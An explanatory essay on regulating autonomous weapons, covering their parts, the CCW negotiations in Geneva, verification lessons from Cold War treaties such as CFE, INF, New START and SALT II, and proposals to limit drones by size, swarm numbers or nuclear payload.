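# Regulating Weapon Platforms or Targeting Software: Arms Control for Autonomous Weapons

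## The parts of an autonomous weapon and where a rule can apply

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, such as landmines and ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Cheap drones and image-recognition software have since expanded what such weapons can attack and where armies might use them. The UN Secretary-General and many governments want binding international rules, while Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing the technology, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States will trust a rule more if they can check that others obey it, and what they can check depends on which part of the weapon the rule covers.

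### From sensor to strike

A drone that hunts armoured vehicles has five main parts. The platform is the physical carrier, in this case a frame with motors and a battery. It carries a sensor, usually a camera, and a warhead, which does the damage. Targeting software turns the sensor's data into a decision about what to strike. It picks out shapes in the image, assigns each to a class such as "lorry" or "tank", scores how good the match is and follows the object from frame to frame. A communications link sends the picture to a human operator, who may be many kilometres away, and carries commands back.

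In a piloted attack, the operator works over a radio link, watching the drone's video, judging that a vehicle is an enemy tank, choosing it over the one beside it and steering the drone towards it. In an autonomous attack, people decide before launch what kind of object counts as a target, where the weapon may search and for how long. After launch, the onboard software looks for objects that match, and it can do this without the link. That is much of the military attraction, because jamming the radio signal does not stop the software.

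The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into its target. According to the legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. The aircraft searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the aircraft breaks off. People have already judged that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match the weapon needs, but nobody has chosen the particular radar it attacks.

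The stored description is a target profile, the set of sensor-detectable features that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signature, heat pattern, shape or speed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

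The parts of an autonomous weapon need not share an airframe. One drone's camera may feed a computer on the ground, which guides a missile from somewhere else, and the roles may change from one attack to the next. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the definition reached at the Geneva talks in September 2026 covers such loose combinations, so it may be impossible to know beforehand which parts make up the weapon. This makes it harder to apply any rule that depends on counting weapons.

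### Identify, select, engage

To engage a target is to apply force to it. The other two verbs in the definition, "identify" and "select", are harder to define. Identification can happen before launch, when people write the target profile, or afterwards, when the weapon detects an object and matches it against that profile. Selection means choosing among candidates, and in military practice it involves many people. In the NATO procedure that Sari describes, political guidance determines which sets of targets may be attacked. Analysts then locate and characterise candidates, test the intelligence behind them and determine whether each is a lawful objective. The military ranks those that pass, and just before the strike the crew confirms that the object it is about to hit is the one on the list.

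Sari concludes that no weapon, however autonomous, performs the whole of identification or selection, and that it is useful to ask which tasks people finish before activation and which they leave to the machine. Staff officers can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but an autonomous weapon has to determine after launch whether the particular object in front of its sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

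The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it can navigate by itself or "lock on" to a pre-defined target. United States policy is similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, because a person has identified the target and the missile only has to reach it.

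Several weapons already in service can select and engage targets on their own. Close-in weapon systems, many of them on warships, are rapid-fire defences against incoming missiles. Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks. Sensor-fused munitions scan the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle that matches their target profile. The ICRC counts all of these as autonomous, along with mines and certain loitering munitions, and notes that none of them has to rely on artificial intelligence. A rule that covered only AI would therefore miss some autonomous weapons. A ban on all autonomous weapons would include defences that navies depend on.

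Except with mines, current practice is fairly cautious. Armed forces mostly aim these weapons at missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and an operator almost always supervises in real time and can intervene. The ICRC worries that these restraints are loosening as militaries bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and broaden the types of target. It is uncertain how far the change has gone. ABC News reported in November 2026 that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not widely.

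### Kinds of rule

A platform rule limits physical weapons or components by type, size, range, payload or number. One example is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which the Geneva talks take place. The protocol "prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness", according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). For drones, a platform rule might set a maximum weight or cap the number of armed drones a state may own.

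A software rule covers how targeting software must behave, be tested or be changed. The Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) included one in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), which says states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. By July 2026 the draft also called for the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in their operation. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep these requirements.

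A human-control rule specifies what people must know, decide or be able to stop, and where, when and against what they may use the weapon. Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects within international law. The measures it lists include limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Campaigners and many states call the aim "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition.

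A single clause can apply to several parts of the weapon. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time, has a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, or both. An operator can deactivate the weapon only if the communications link works, the software acts on the stop command and the operator is paying attention. A self-destruct charge is hardware, although software may control when it fires.

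### Two quadcopters

Verification means gathering evidence that a state is keeping an agreement, using methods other parties can trust. It works only if a violation leaves a trace that compliance would not, and someone can look for that trace.

Suppose two quadcopters have the same frame, camera, onboard computer and explosive charge. A pilot steers the first to impact, but a software update lets the second finish the attack alone. Whether the update makes the second an autonomous weapon depends on who or what selects the target. If the pilot marks one lorry on the screen and the drone follows and hits it, even after the enemy has jammed the radio, a person selected the target and the drone only locked on to it. If the pilot releases the drone over a road to hit any military lorry it finds, the software selects the target. One update could contain both modes, with a menu setting to switch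 between them.

The expert group's Chair said in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that the agreed definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. A drone with both modes would therefore count as autonomous whichever mode its crew used. The first quadcopter apparently would not count, even though a single download would give it the same capability.

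An inspector visiting the depot could count the two drones, weigh them and measure the charge, which would be enough to verify a treaty that capped weight or numbers. To check for autonomy, the inspector would have to read the onboard computer's memory, because the drones otherwise look alike inside and out. The owner has good reason to refuse, because files that reveal how a drone recognises a lorry also help an enemy disguise one. At the same United Nations meeting, Turkey stated for the record that the group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Even if the inspector gained access and found only the piloting software, the owner could install the update once the inspector had left.

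A customs officer working from a crate and its papers can check the camera and the processor against a list of controlled goods and ask who the buyer is, but these two drones would either both pass or both fail. The update does not have to be in the crate, because the buyer can download it later or write it.

A battlefield investigator has to work from wreckage, because the explosive charge has gone off beside the drone's electronics. Serial numbers on the fragments may lead to the manufacturer, and if a memory chip has survived, a laboratory may recover the software. Recordings of radio traffic can help show whether the drone steered itself. If it kept turning after a moving lorry while its radio frequencies were being jammed, it was probably steering itself, though a pilot could have flown it through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Even good evidence of self-steering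 would not show whether a pilot locked the drone on to the lorry or the drone found it by itself, because the last two hundred metres of flight can be identical in both cases. The mission log and the pilot's screen recording would show which happened, but the attacker holds those records.

Rules about place would give the investigator more evidence to use. If a state had promised to release such drones only inside a marked zone, a crater outside the zone would be evidence of a breach, provided the investigator could also show that the drone was autonomous.

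### Having a weapon and using it

Arms control limits which weapons a state may build, store, deploy or sell. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, mainly limits how the parties to a war use their weapons. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would do civilians excessive harm for the military advantage expected, and take precautions to spare them. Chemical weapons are subject to both kinds of rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, and a 1993 convention also banned making and stockpiling them.

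A ban on possessing a weapon is easier to check than a rule on its use, because inspectors can find a forbidden stockpile in a warehouse in peacetime. An unlawful attack is over in seconds, often on ground that one side controls, and judging it requires knowing what the commander knew at the time.

Some rules apply to the weapon itself but depend on how it could be used. Under the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft, states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. These restrictions resemble arms control, but deciding which weapons they cover requires a legal judgement about use, so an inspector in a warehouse would have nothing to measure.

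In arms control, verification is a check by one state on another. Humanitarian lawyers also use the word "verify", but they mean an attacker's check that a target is a military one. The attacker has a duty to do everything feasible to make this check.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

UNODA describes the CCW as an instrument of humanitarian law, though some of its protocols restrict transfers as well as use. The Convention itself is a framework of general provisions, including how states join and add protocols. The restrictions on weapons are in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to become a party and can decline the others. In July 2023 the Convention had 126 parties, of which 119 had accepted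 the protocol on fragments and only 97 the one on unexploded munitions. Any party may propose a further protocol. One on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that chose to join it, but the 1995 laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because states adopted it before anyone had used the weapon.

The parties, which numbered 128 by November 2026, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. This greatly affects drafting. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had fundamentally changed the expert group's text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the result was no single delegation's preferred outcome.

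The parties decided in 2013 to begin talks. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the formal expert group first met in November 2017 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. The Chair produced successive drafts, known as the rolling text, from 2024 until the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In November the Review Conference extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules.

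The Convention has little verification machinery. UNODA's list of its key obligations includes no duty to declare stocks or admit inspectors. The protocol on mines, as published in the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD)'s *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, has an article on consultations among its parties. Under the December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, each state would review the legality of its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. Any exchange of review practices with other states would be voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A government that suspected a neighbour of updating its quadcopters could raise the matter at a meeting in Geneva, but the Convention would give it no right to send inspectors.

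## How earlier treaties limited physical weapons and checked compliance

Unlike the CCW, several arms control treaties since the late Cold War have let states inspect each other's weapons. These treaties limited tanks, missiles and bombers by number or range, and specified what inspectors could count, open and photograph.

### Counting tanks

NATO and Warsaw Pact governments signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) so that neither alliance could launch a surprise attack in Europe. It set equal limits for both alliances on five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals.

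| Equipment | Ceiling per alliance | Main defining features |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | Tracked, at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, rotating gun of at least 75 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | Armoured, able to cross country, carrying an infantry squad or a heavy gun |
| Artillery | 20,000 | Calibre of at least 100 mm |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | Fixed or variable wings, armed to engage targets |
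| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | Guided weapons with an integrated aiming system |

No single state could hold more than about a third of the total, which for tanks meant 13,300.

Anyone with a weighbridge and a tape measure can apply most of the tank definition. The weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, so the result does not depend on what the vehicle is carrying.

The treaty needed extra rules for vehicles that were hard to classify. Armies often build a command post or workshop on the chassis of a troop carrier, and the two may look the same from outside. The treaty called these vehicles "look-alikes" and did not count them towards the ceilings if they had no gun of 20 mm or more and could not carry an infantry squad. States still had to report them, and an inspector could ask the crew to open the doors and then look in from outside.

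All other equipment in the five categories counted unless it met a listed exception, such as museum pieces or vehicles still in the factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* notes that the rule also covered equipment held outside the regular armed forces. A state therefore could not lower its tank count by transferring tanks to another ministry.

Each state regularly told the others what it held and where. The UK government's *Statistical Bulletin 4.02* (2014), for example, records a 9% fall in British tanks within the treaty's scope between 2013 and 2014. Inspectors checked a sample of these declarations. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, each state had to accept inspections equal to 20% of its declared units and sites in the treaty's first 120 days. The figure fell to 10% a year while states destroyed surplus equipment, returned to 20% for the next 120 days and then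 settled at 15% a year. At that rate, a typical regiment could expect an inspection about once every seven years, at a time it could not predict.

The inspecting state gave at least 36 hours' notice before its team arrived in the country. The team named the site only after landing, and the host state normally had to get the team there within nine hours, which left little time to move a regiment's tanks. States could also request "challenge" inspections of undeclared areas of up to 65 square kilometres.

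Inspectors saw very little of the technology. They brought binoculars, cameras and tape measures, and could examine equipment only as far as they needed to confirm its number and type. The hosts could cover sensitive parts and refuse access to containers less than two metres in any dimension, and to rooms whose only doors were no more than two metres wide. Those limits protected secrets with little effect on the count, because a tank would not fit in such a container or through such a door, although a quadcopter would.

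By the first review conference in 1996, the parties had eliminated more than 58,000 pieces of equipment and carried out more than 2,500 inspections. Watson (2020) gives later totals of over 70,000 weapons systems and over 5,000 inspections, though she faults Europe's conventional arms control regime for not covering new technologies.

Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023 (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023). NATO replied that it would be "unsustainable" for its members to abide by the treaty while Russia did not. The United States suspended its obligations from 7 December, citing Russia's withdrawal and the war against Ukraine (Sullivan, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, 2023).

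### Banning missiles by range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because finding a single banned missile proves a violation, without a count of the total.

Range is harder to observe than weight. The treaty defined the range of any new ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, which the other side could track by radar and satellite. It defined the range of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. This is harder for the other side to verify, because the owner can end a test flight early.

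The treaty resolved many doubtful cases against the owner. If a state had tested one missile for delivering weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. A launch canister for an intermediate-range ballistic missile counted as a complete missile unless the owner proved that it did not contain one. Inspectors therefore did not have to open every canister, and a state gained nothing by keeping empty ones.

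The treaty led to the elimination of 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In an initial 90-day period, inspectors checked every declared facility, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. International Information Programs, a US government outlet, counts 851 American inspections over the 13 years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The short-notice quotas allowed each side only 185 of these. Other inspections covered the opening declarations, the destruction of missiles and the closing of bases.

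The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like one from a banned missile, so American inspectors gained the right to monitor the plant's gates continuously. Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. For at most three years, either side could also ask the other, six times a year, to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters at a base for mobile missiles with ranges above the ban. The other side had six hours to comply and had to leave the missiles visible to satellites.

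The treaty had no end date, but its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. It collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that the main American accusation concerned Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. By then, the treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspect the other's missiles.

### Counting warheads

The *New START Treaty*, which entered into force in 2011, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Each side could deploy a total of up to 700 intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 1,550 warheads. Each could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

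Satellites can't see a missile's warheads because they sit under its nose cone. The earlier START I treaty therefore attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile. New START instead counted the actual re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Each shell can carry only one warhead, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, so inspectors could count the shells without examining the warheads inside. Each bomber counted as one warhead, which understated what bombers could carry but meant that inspectors only had to count the bombers.

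The treaty also defined when a new weapon began to count. A missile counted when it first left the factory, a silo when its door was first installed and closed, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building. Satellites have a chance of photographing all these events.

The treaty's protocol allowed each side ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year. Type One inspections took place at operating bases and covered deployed weapons and the warheads on them. Type Two inspections covered weapons in storage and confirmed that a state had destroyed or converted others. Both governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

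New START expired in February 2026, at the end of its permitted term. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that had run out by August. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. At the end of September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

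### Differences visible from orbit

SALT II (1979) capped American and Soviet strategic weapons before either side was willing to admit inspectors, so each had to rely on "national technical means", chiefly its own satellites and radars. This worked for missile silos, which are large and fixed. Aircraft were harder to check because the same airframe could serve as a bomber, a refuelling tanker or a patrol plane.

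The negotiators settled on "functionally related observable differences". An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was exempt from the limits only if it had visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to verify these differences by national technical means. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

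The words "functionally related" matter because an easily visible difference, such as a white stripe along the fuselage, does not stop an aircraft from dropping bombs. Lacking a bomb bay does, at least until someone rebuilds the aircraft. The treaty set a weaker standard for existing bombers without long-range cruise missiles, which only had to look different from those equipped with them. It also exempted by name the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to a Soviet bomber.

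When outsiders could not tell which weapons a limit covered, the treaty sometimes counted them all. For example, it counted every intercontinental missile launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, towards the limit on launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, apparently because the silos there looked too similar.

Under SALT II, an unarmed drone did not count as a cruise missile if its external design distinguished it from one, and neither side could convert such drones into long-range cruise missiles. This test was reasonable in 1979 because a cruise missile needed an airframe built around its engine, fuel and warhead. States could agree to paint piloted quadcopters yellow to distinguish them from autonomous ones, but a software update could still make a yellow quadcopter autonomous.

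### Munitions that switch themselves off

Some later treaties regulate how a munition works as well as its size. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive charges over an area. Many of these charges don't explode when they land and can kill people years later. States concluded the convention in 2008 outside the CCW. CCW members also negotiated on cluster munitions for nearly seven weeks that year but didn't agree on a text.

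The convention's definition, in the text published by the United Nations, covers munitions designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A weapon is exempt if it meets all of these criteria:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
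- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* stresses that a weapon that meets only four of the criteria is still banned. An inspector could check the first two criteria with a set of scales. Checking the last two would require taking a submunition apart, and even then, finding the mechanism would not show how often it works.

The single-target criterion is a rule about targeting. In effect, it exempts some sensor-fused munitions, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, because they detect and attack individual vehicles instead of scattering explosives over an area. The drafters were worried about area effects and unexploded charges, and a submunition that finds its own target reduces both. A state that destroyed all its banned cluster munitions could therefore replace them with these autonomous munitions and still comply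 fully.

The CCW's amended mine protocol prohibits anti-personnel mines with too little metal for standard demining equipment to detect, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. It also sets maximum failure rates. The text of *Amended Protocol II* requires weapons to "strictly comply" with a technical annex. Under the annex, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If a tenth of the mines survive the first mechanism, the backup has to disable 99% of the survivors.

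No one can tell a mine's failure rate by looking at it. To be 95% confident that a type of mine meets the one-in-a-thousand standard, a tester would have to try about 3,000 of them and find none still working. The manufacturer can do this on its own range, but the protocol gives other states no right to repeat the test, so they have to trust the result.

The CCW's ban on blinding lasers depends on the designer's intentions. It covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind as one of their combat functions. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Some of these can damage eyes, but the ban does not cover blinding as an incidental effect. It could therefore apply to only one of two devices with similar beams. Design documents, training manuals and sales brochures would be better evidence of intent than the hardware, but the weapon's owner holds most of them.

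### When counting works

The weapons that inspectors counted successfully were large. A tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and needs a large shed, and an intercontinental missile needs a silo, a submarine or a long lorry. These weapons were also few enough for inspections to be useful. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides together made 1,391 inspections in 13 years, about one for every two missiles destroyed. Governments or their contractors built the weapons in a small number of known factories, so inspectors could monitor the factory gates. By contrast, a workshop that assembles small drones from commercial parts can move to another building within days.

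A weapon's appearance also had to be a reliable guide to its capability, and to remain so between checks. A tank with its gun removed cannot fight as a tank, and fitting another takes time, tools and a replacement gun. Converting a permitted weapon into a forbidden one therefore usually took longer than the interval between inspections or satellite passes. Bombers and tankers were already harder to judge by appearance in 1979, and needed deliberate physical alterations to make their capabilities visible again.

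Even good physical definitions become outdated as weapons change. The CFE definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, so it could arguably cover a large armed fixed-wing drone. A quadcopter that carries one explosive charge and crashes into its target does not fit clearly into any of the five categories, though several thousand of them might serve the same purpose as an artillery brigade. The parties could update the treaty's lists of equipment, but only by consensus.

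There is also good evidence that inspection is not essential. Neither side ever ratified SALT II, and it allowed no base visits, yet both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The protocol against blinding lasers has no inspectors, but as far as is publicly known, no army has made them a standard weapon, probably because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and little wish to see their own blinded. Conversely, thousands of inspections did not save the CFE Treaty once Russia no longer wanted it.

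States seem able to keep a limit without inspectors when they have little to gain by breaking it, or when satellites can observe most of what matters. They have more trouble settling accusations of violations. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Soviet negotiators had left crucial terms undefined to suit weapons they were about to test, so that no agreed text supported American complaints. The INF Treaty defined range precisely, but its inspections had ended years before the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

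## Proposals to limit autonomous weapons by size, type or number

Inspectors could count tanks and missiles because those weapons were large, scarce and slow to convert. Several researchers have looked for features of autonomous weapons that outsiders could also measure, and have suggested limits on size, payload, endurance and number. They have warned in particular about autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

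### Measuring the weapon and ignoring its software

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) make the clearest case for such limits in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They discuss four ways to verify limits on weapons whose software outsiders cannot see: inspecting the software, restricting the weapon's physical characteristics, regulating its outward behaviour (for example, how an armed robotic ship acts near other ships) and restricting the computing hardware behind it.

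A treaty could limit only physical features that are easy to observe and difficult to change, such as size, weight, power, endurance and payload, and let each state install whatever sensors and software it liked. States worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could therefore ban all armed small drones, including piloted ones. Scharre and Lamberth point out that several Cold War treaties took this approach. The parties were mainly concerned about nuclear warheads, but they limited whole classes of missile because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

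The study offers limits on size, type or number as an option but sets no thresholds. The best feature to limit depends on which harm states want to prevent, and every choice has drawbacks.

| Limit on all armed drones | Harm it could reduce | What it would ban unnecessarily | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size or payload | Mass attacks on people with small, cheap drones | Small piloted drones | Large autonomous aircraft, ships and vehicles |
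| Maximum size or payload | Heavy damage from one mistaken strike | Large piloted drones | Swarms of small autonomous drones |
| Maximum endurance | Long searches, during which civilians may enter the area | Piloted drones that patrol for hours | Drones that find their own targets within minutes |

Endurance is also the hardest of these to check. An owner can end a test flight early to hide the weapon's full endurance, as with cruise missiles under the INF Treaty, or fit a larger battery later.

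### A minimum size

Most of the debate has been about small drones, largely because of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether autonomous weapons will hit the wrong people by accident, and he is more worried about deliberate mass killing. An uncrewed tank is still expensive and hard to hide. With a new American tank costing around $9 million, he told Breaking Defense, "there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city", and a small drone that needs no pilot could be one of them.

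In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying just enough explosive to kill a person at close range. He suggests that a shipping container could hold a million of them, though he calls the scenario speculative. A million would fit in a 40-foot container only if each fitted into a cube about four centimetres across, with no packaging. But even 100,000 would be a formidable weapon if one person could launch them all with a single command.

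Russell hopes this prospect will appeal to the great powers' self-interest. American scientists warned in the 1960s that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 after concluding that they would make the United States less secure. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, similarly told TNW (2021) that militarily dominant countries would lose most from autonomous weapons because the weapons are so cheap.

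In late 2019, Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. After making little progress, the group discussed a compromise that would ban autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, but not small weapons for killing people. Russell, who took part, compares the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams.

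This compromise would be harder to verify than the ban in Scharre and Lamberth's example. If all armed small drones were illegal, an inspector would only need to measure and weigh each drone. Under the Boston compromise, measurement would be enough only for weapons above the threshold. Small piloted drones would remain legal, so the inspector would have to find out what each small drone's software could do.

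The threshold is also hard to set. A minimum payload of 400 grams would allow the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone roughly the size of a dinner plate that carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive. Yet Russell gives it as an example of an autonomous weapon that has already hunted people, citing a UN report on fighting in Libya in 2020. The report's phrase "remotely engaged" leaves some doubt about how autonomous the attacks were. A higher minimum would ban the Kargu-2, but manufacturers could respond with slightly heavier drones.

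In *Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, Altmann, Pilch and Suter (2021) of the Technical University of Dortmund define an uncrewed aircraft as "small" if it measures up to two metres and "very small" if it measures up to 20 centimetres. In May 2021 their database listed 152 types from 27 countries, including 24 armed types from ten countries. A later Dortmund report, *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, recommends banning autonomous attack and armed autonomous swarms regardless of size, with other limits as a fallback if states refuse.

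Russell also prefers a total ban. He thinks banning only small weapons would be better than nothing, but would amount to accepting that machines may decide whom to kill. He expects manufacturers to keep pushing for smaller weapons and a black market to develop. A weapon's size also does not determine whether it attacks people. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, says states in Geneva have failed to address weapons that do.

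The 1899 ban on projectiles filled with poison gas is another reason for caution. It did not cover gas released from canisters, and Germany used this loophole to defend its attack at Ypres in 1915. In *A security perspective*, Scharre concludes that bans on weapons that do not yet exist last longer when they are simple and focus on the weapon's purpose. Scharre and Lamberth give the same advice in their study, although it conflicts somewhat with their option of limiting size.

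### Limits on swarms

A limit on numbers would address mass attacks more directly. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, argued in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that states should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. He reasons that such swarms cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that an attacker can increase the harm by adding more drones. Some existing law might then apply, because the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict weapons of mass destruction without specifically defining them, according to War on the Rocks. But those treaties would do little about swarms over a city, so the classification would probably serve mainly to stigmatise the weapons.

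A numerical limit on swarms would need to define what counts as one. The US Government Accountability Office defines a swarm as three or more coordinated drones, according to *The Regulation of Emerging Risks in Swarm Drone Technologies* (Sohail and Aatif, 2025). That definition would include three scout drones sharing a map. Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) argues that the essential feature of a swarm is the drones' ability to coordinate and act as one, whatever their number. A longer study by Kallenborn treats drones as a single swarm if they share an objective and autonomously exchange information that affects their actions, even if they are miles apart.

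A cap on swarm size would be easy to evade. If the limit were 100, a commander could launch ten groups of 100 and let the software link them in flight. Observers could count the drones but would have trouble proving that they were working together. Large formations also have civilian uses, such as the thousand drones that formed pictures in the sky at the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Kallenborn is more hopeful about gathering evidence after an attack. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he argues that people cannot directly control 1,000 or 10,000 drones flying together, so anyone who sees such a swarm can infer a high degree of autonomy. Defenders would also shoot down many of the drones, leaving wreckage to examine. Inferring autonomy from the swarm's size is reasonable if the drones are tightly coordinated. But each drone in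 a large group can have its own pilot, and a swarm that keeps its own formation may still rely on a person to choose the targets.

In the same conversation, Russell proposed a fixed ratio between the number of weapons a state builds and the number of stations from which people control them. If a state had a couple of hundred million drones and five control stations, it could hardly be planning to have people approve each attack. The rule is attractive because it tests for human control by counting, but an army that uses only piloted drones could break it too. A crew that loses ten drones a day needs about 900 to fight for three months, so a large stockpile may mean only that the army expects a long war. An army could also comply with the rule after replacing the people at its control stations with software, as Russell acknowledges. And the stations will be hard to count if each is little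 more than a radio, a screen and a handset.

Russell's other minimum requirement is that the onboard computer have no physical connection to the firing circuits, so that a person has to fire the weapon by remote control. A software update alone could not remove that safeguard. However, an inspector would have to open the drone to check it, and armies would lose the resistance to jamming that makes autonomy attractive. The safeguard also works better for guns and missiles than for a drone that crashes into its target. If the pilot could arm the explosive early in the flight, the software might still choose where to crash.

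Russell's more modest aim is to prevent mass production. He told Breaking Defense that no spy agency or monitoring regime could stop everyone from making small numbers of these weapons, but that a treaty could stop countries and companies from openly making swarms. He suggested inspections like those for chemical weapons. In the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he points to American rules on how much uranium a person may buy or possess. On the podcast he predicted that terrorists would eventually attack with 20 or 30 autonomous drones whatever the law said, but that killing on the scale of a city would require an industry. Small drones have far more everyday uses than uranium, though, so limiting how many a person may buy or possess would affect many more legitimate buyers.

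### Nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles

Kallenborn also warned on the podcast about autonomous weapons that carry nuclear warheads, because an error by one could start a nuclear war. He did not draft a rule, but a simple one would ban states from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, ships or submarines.

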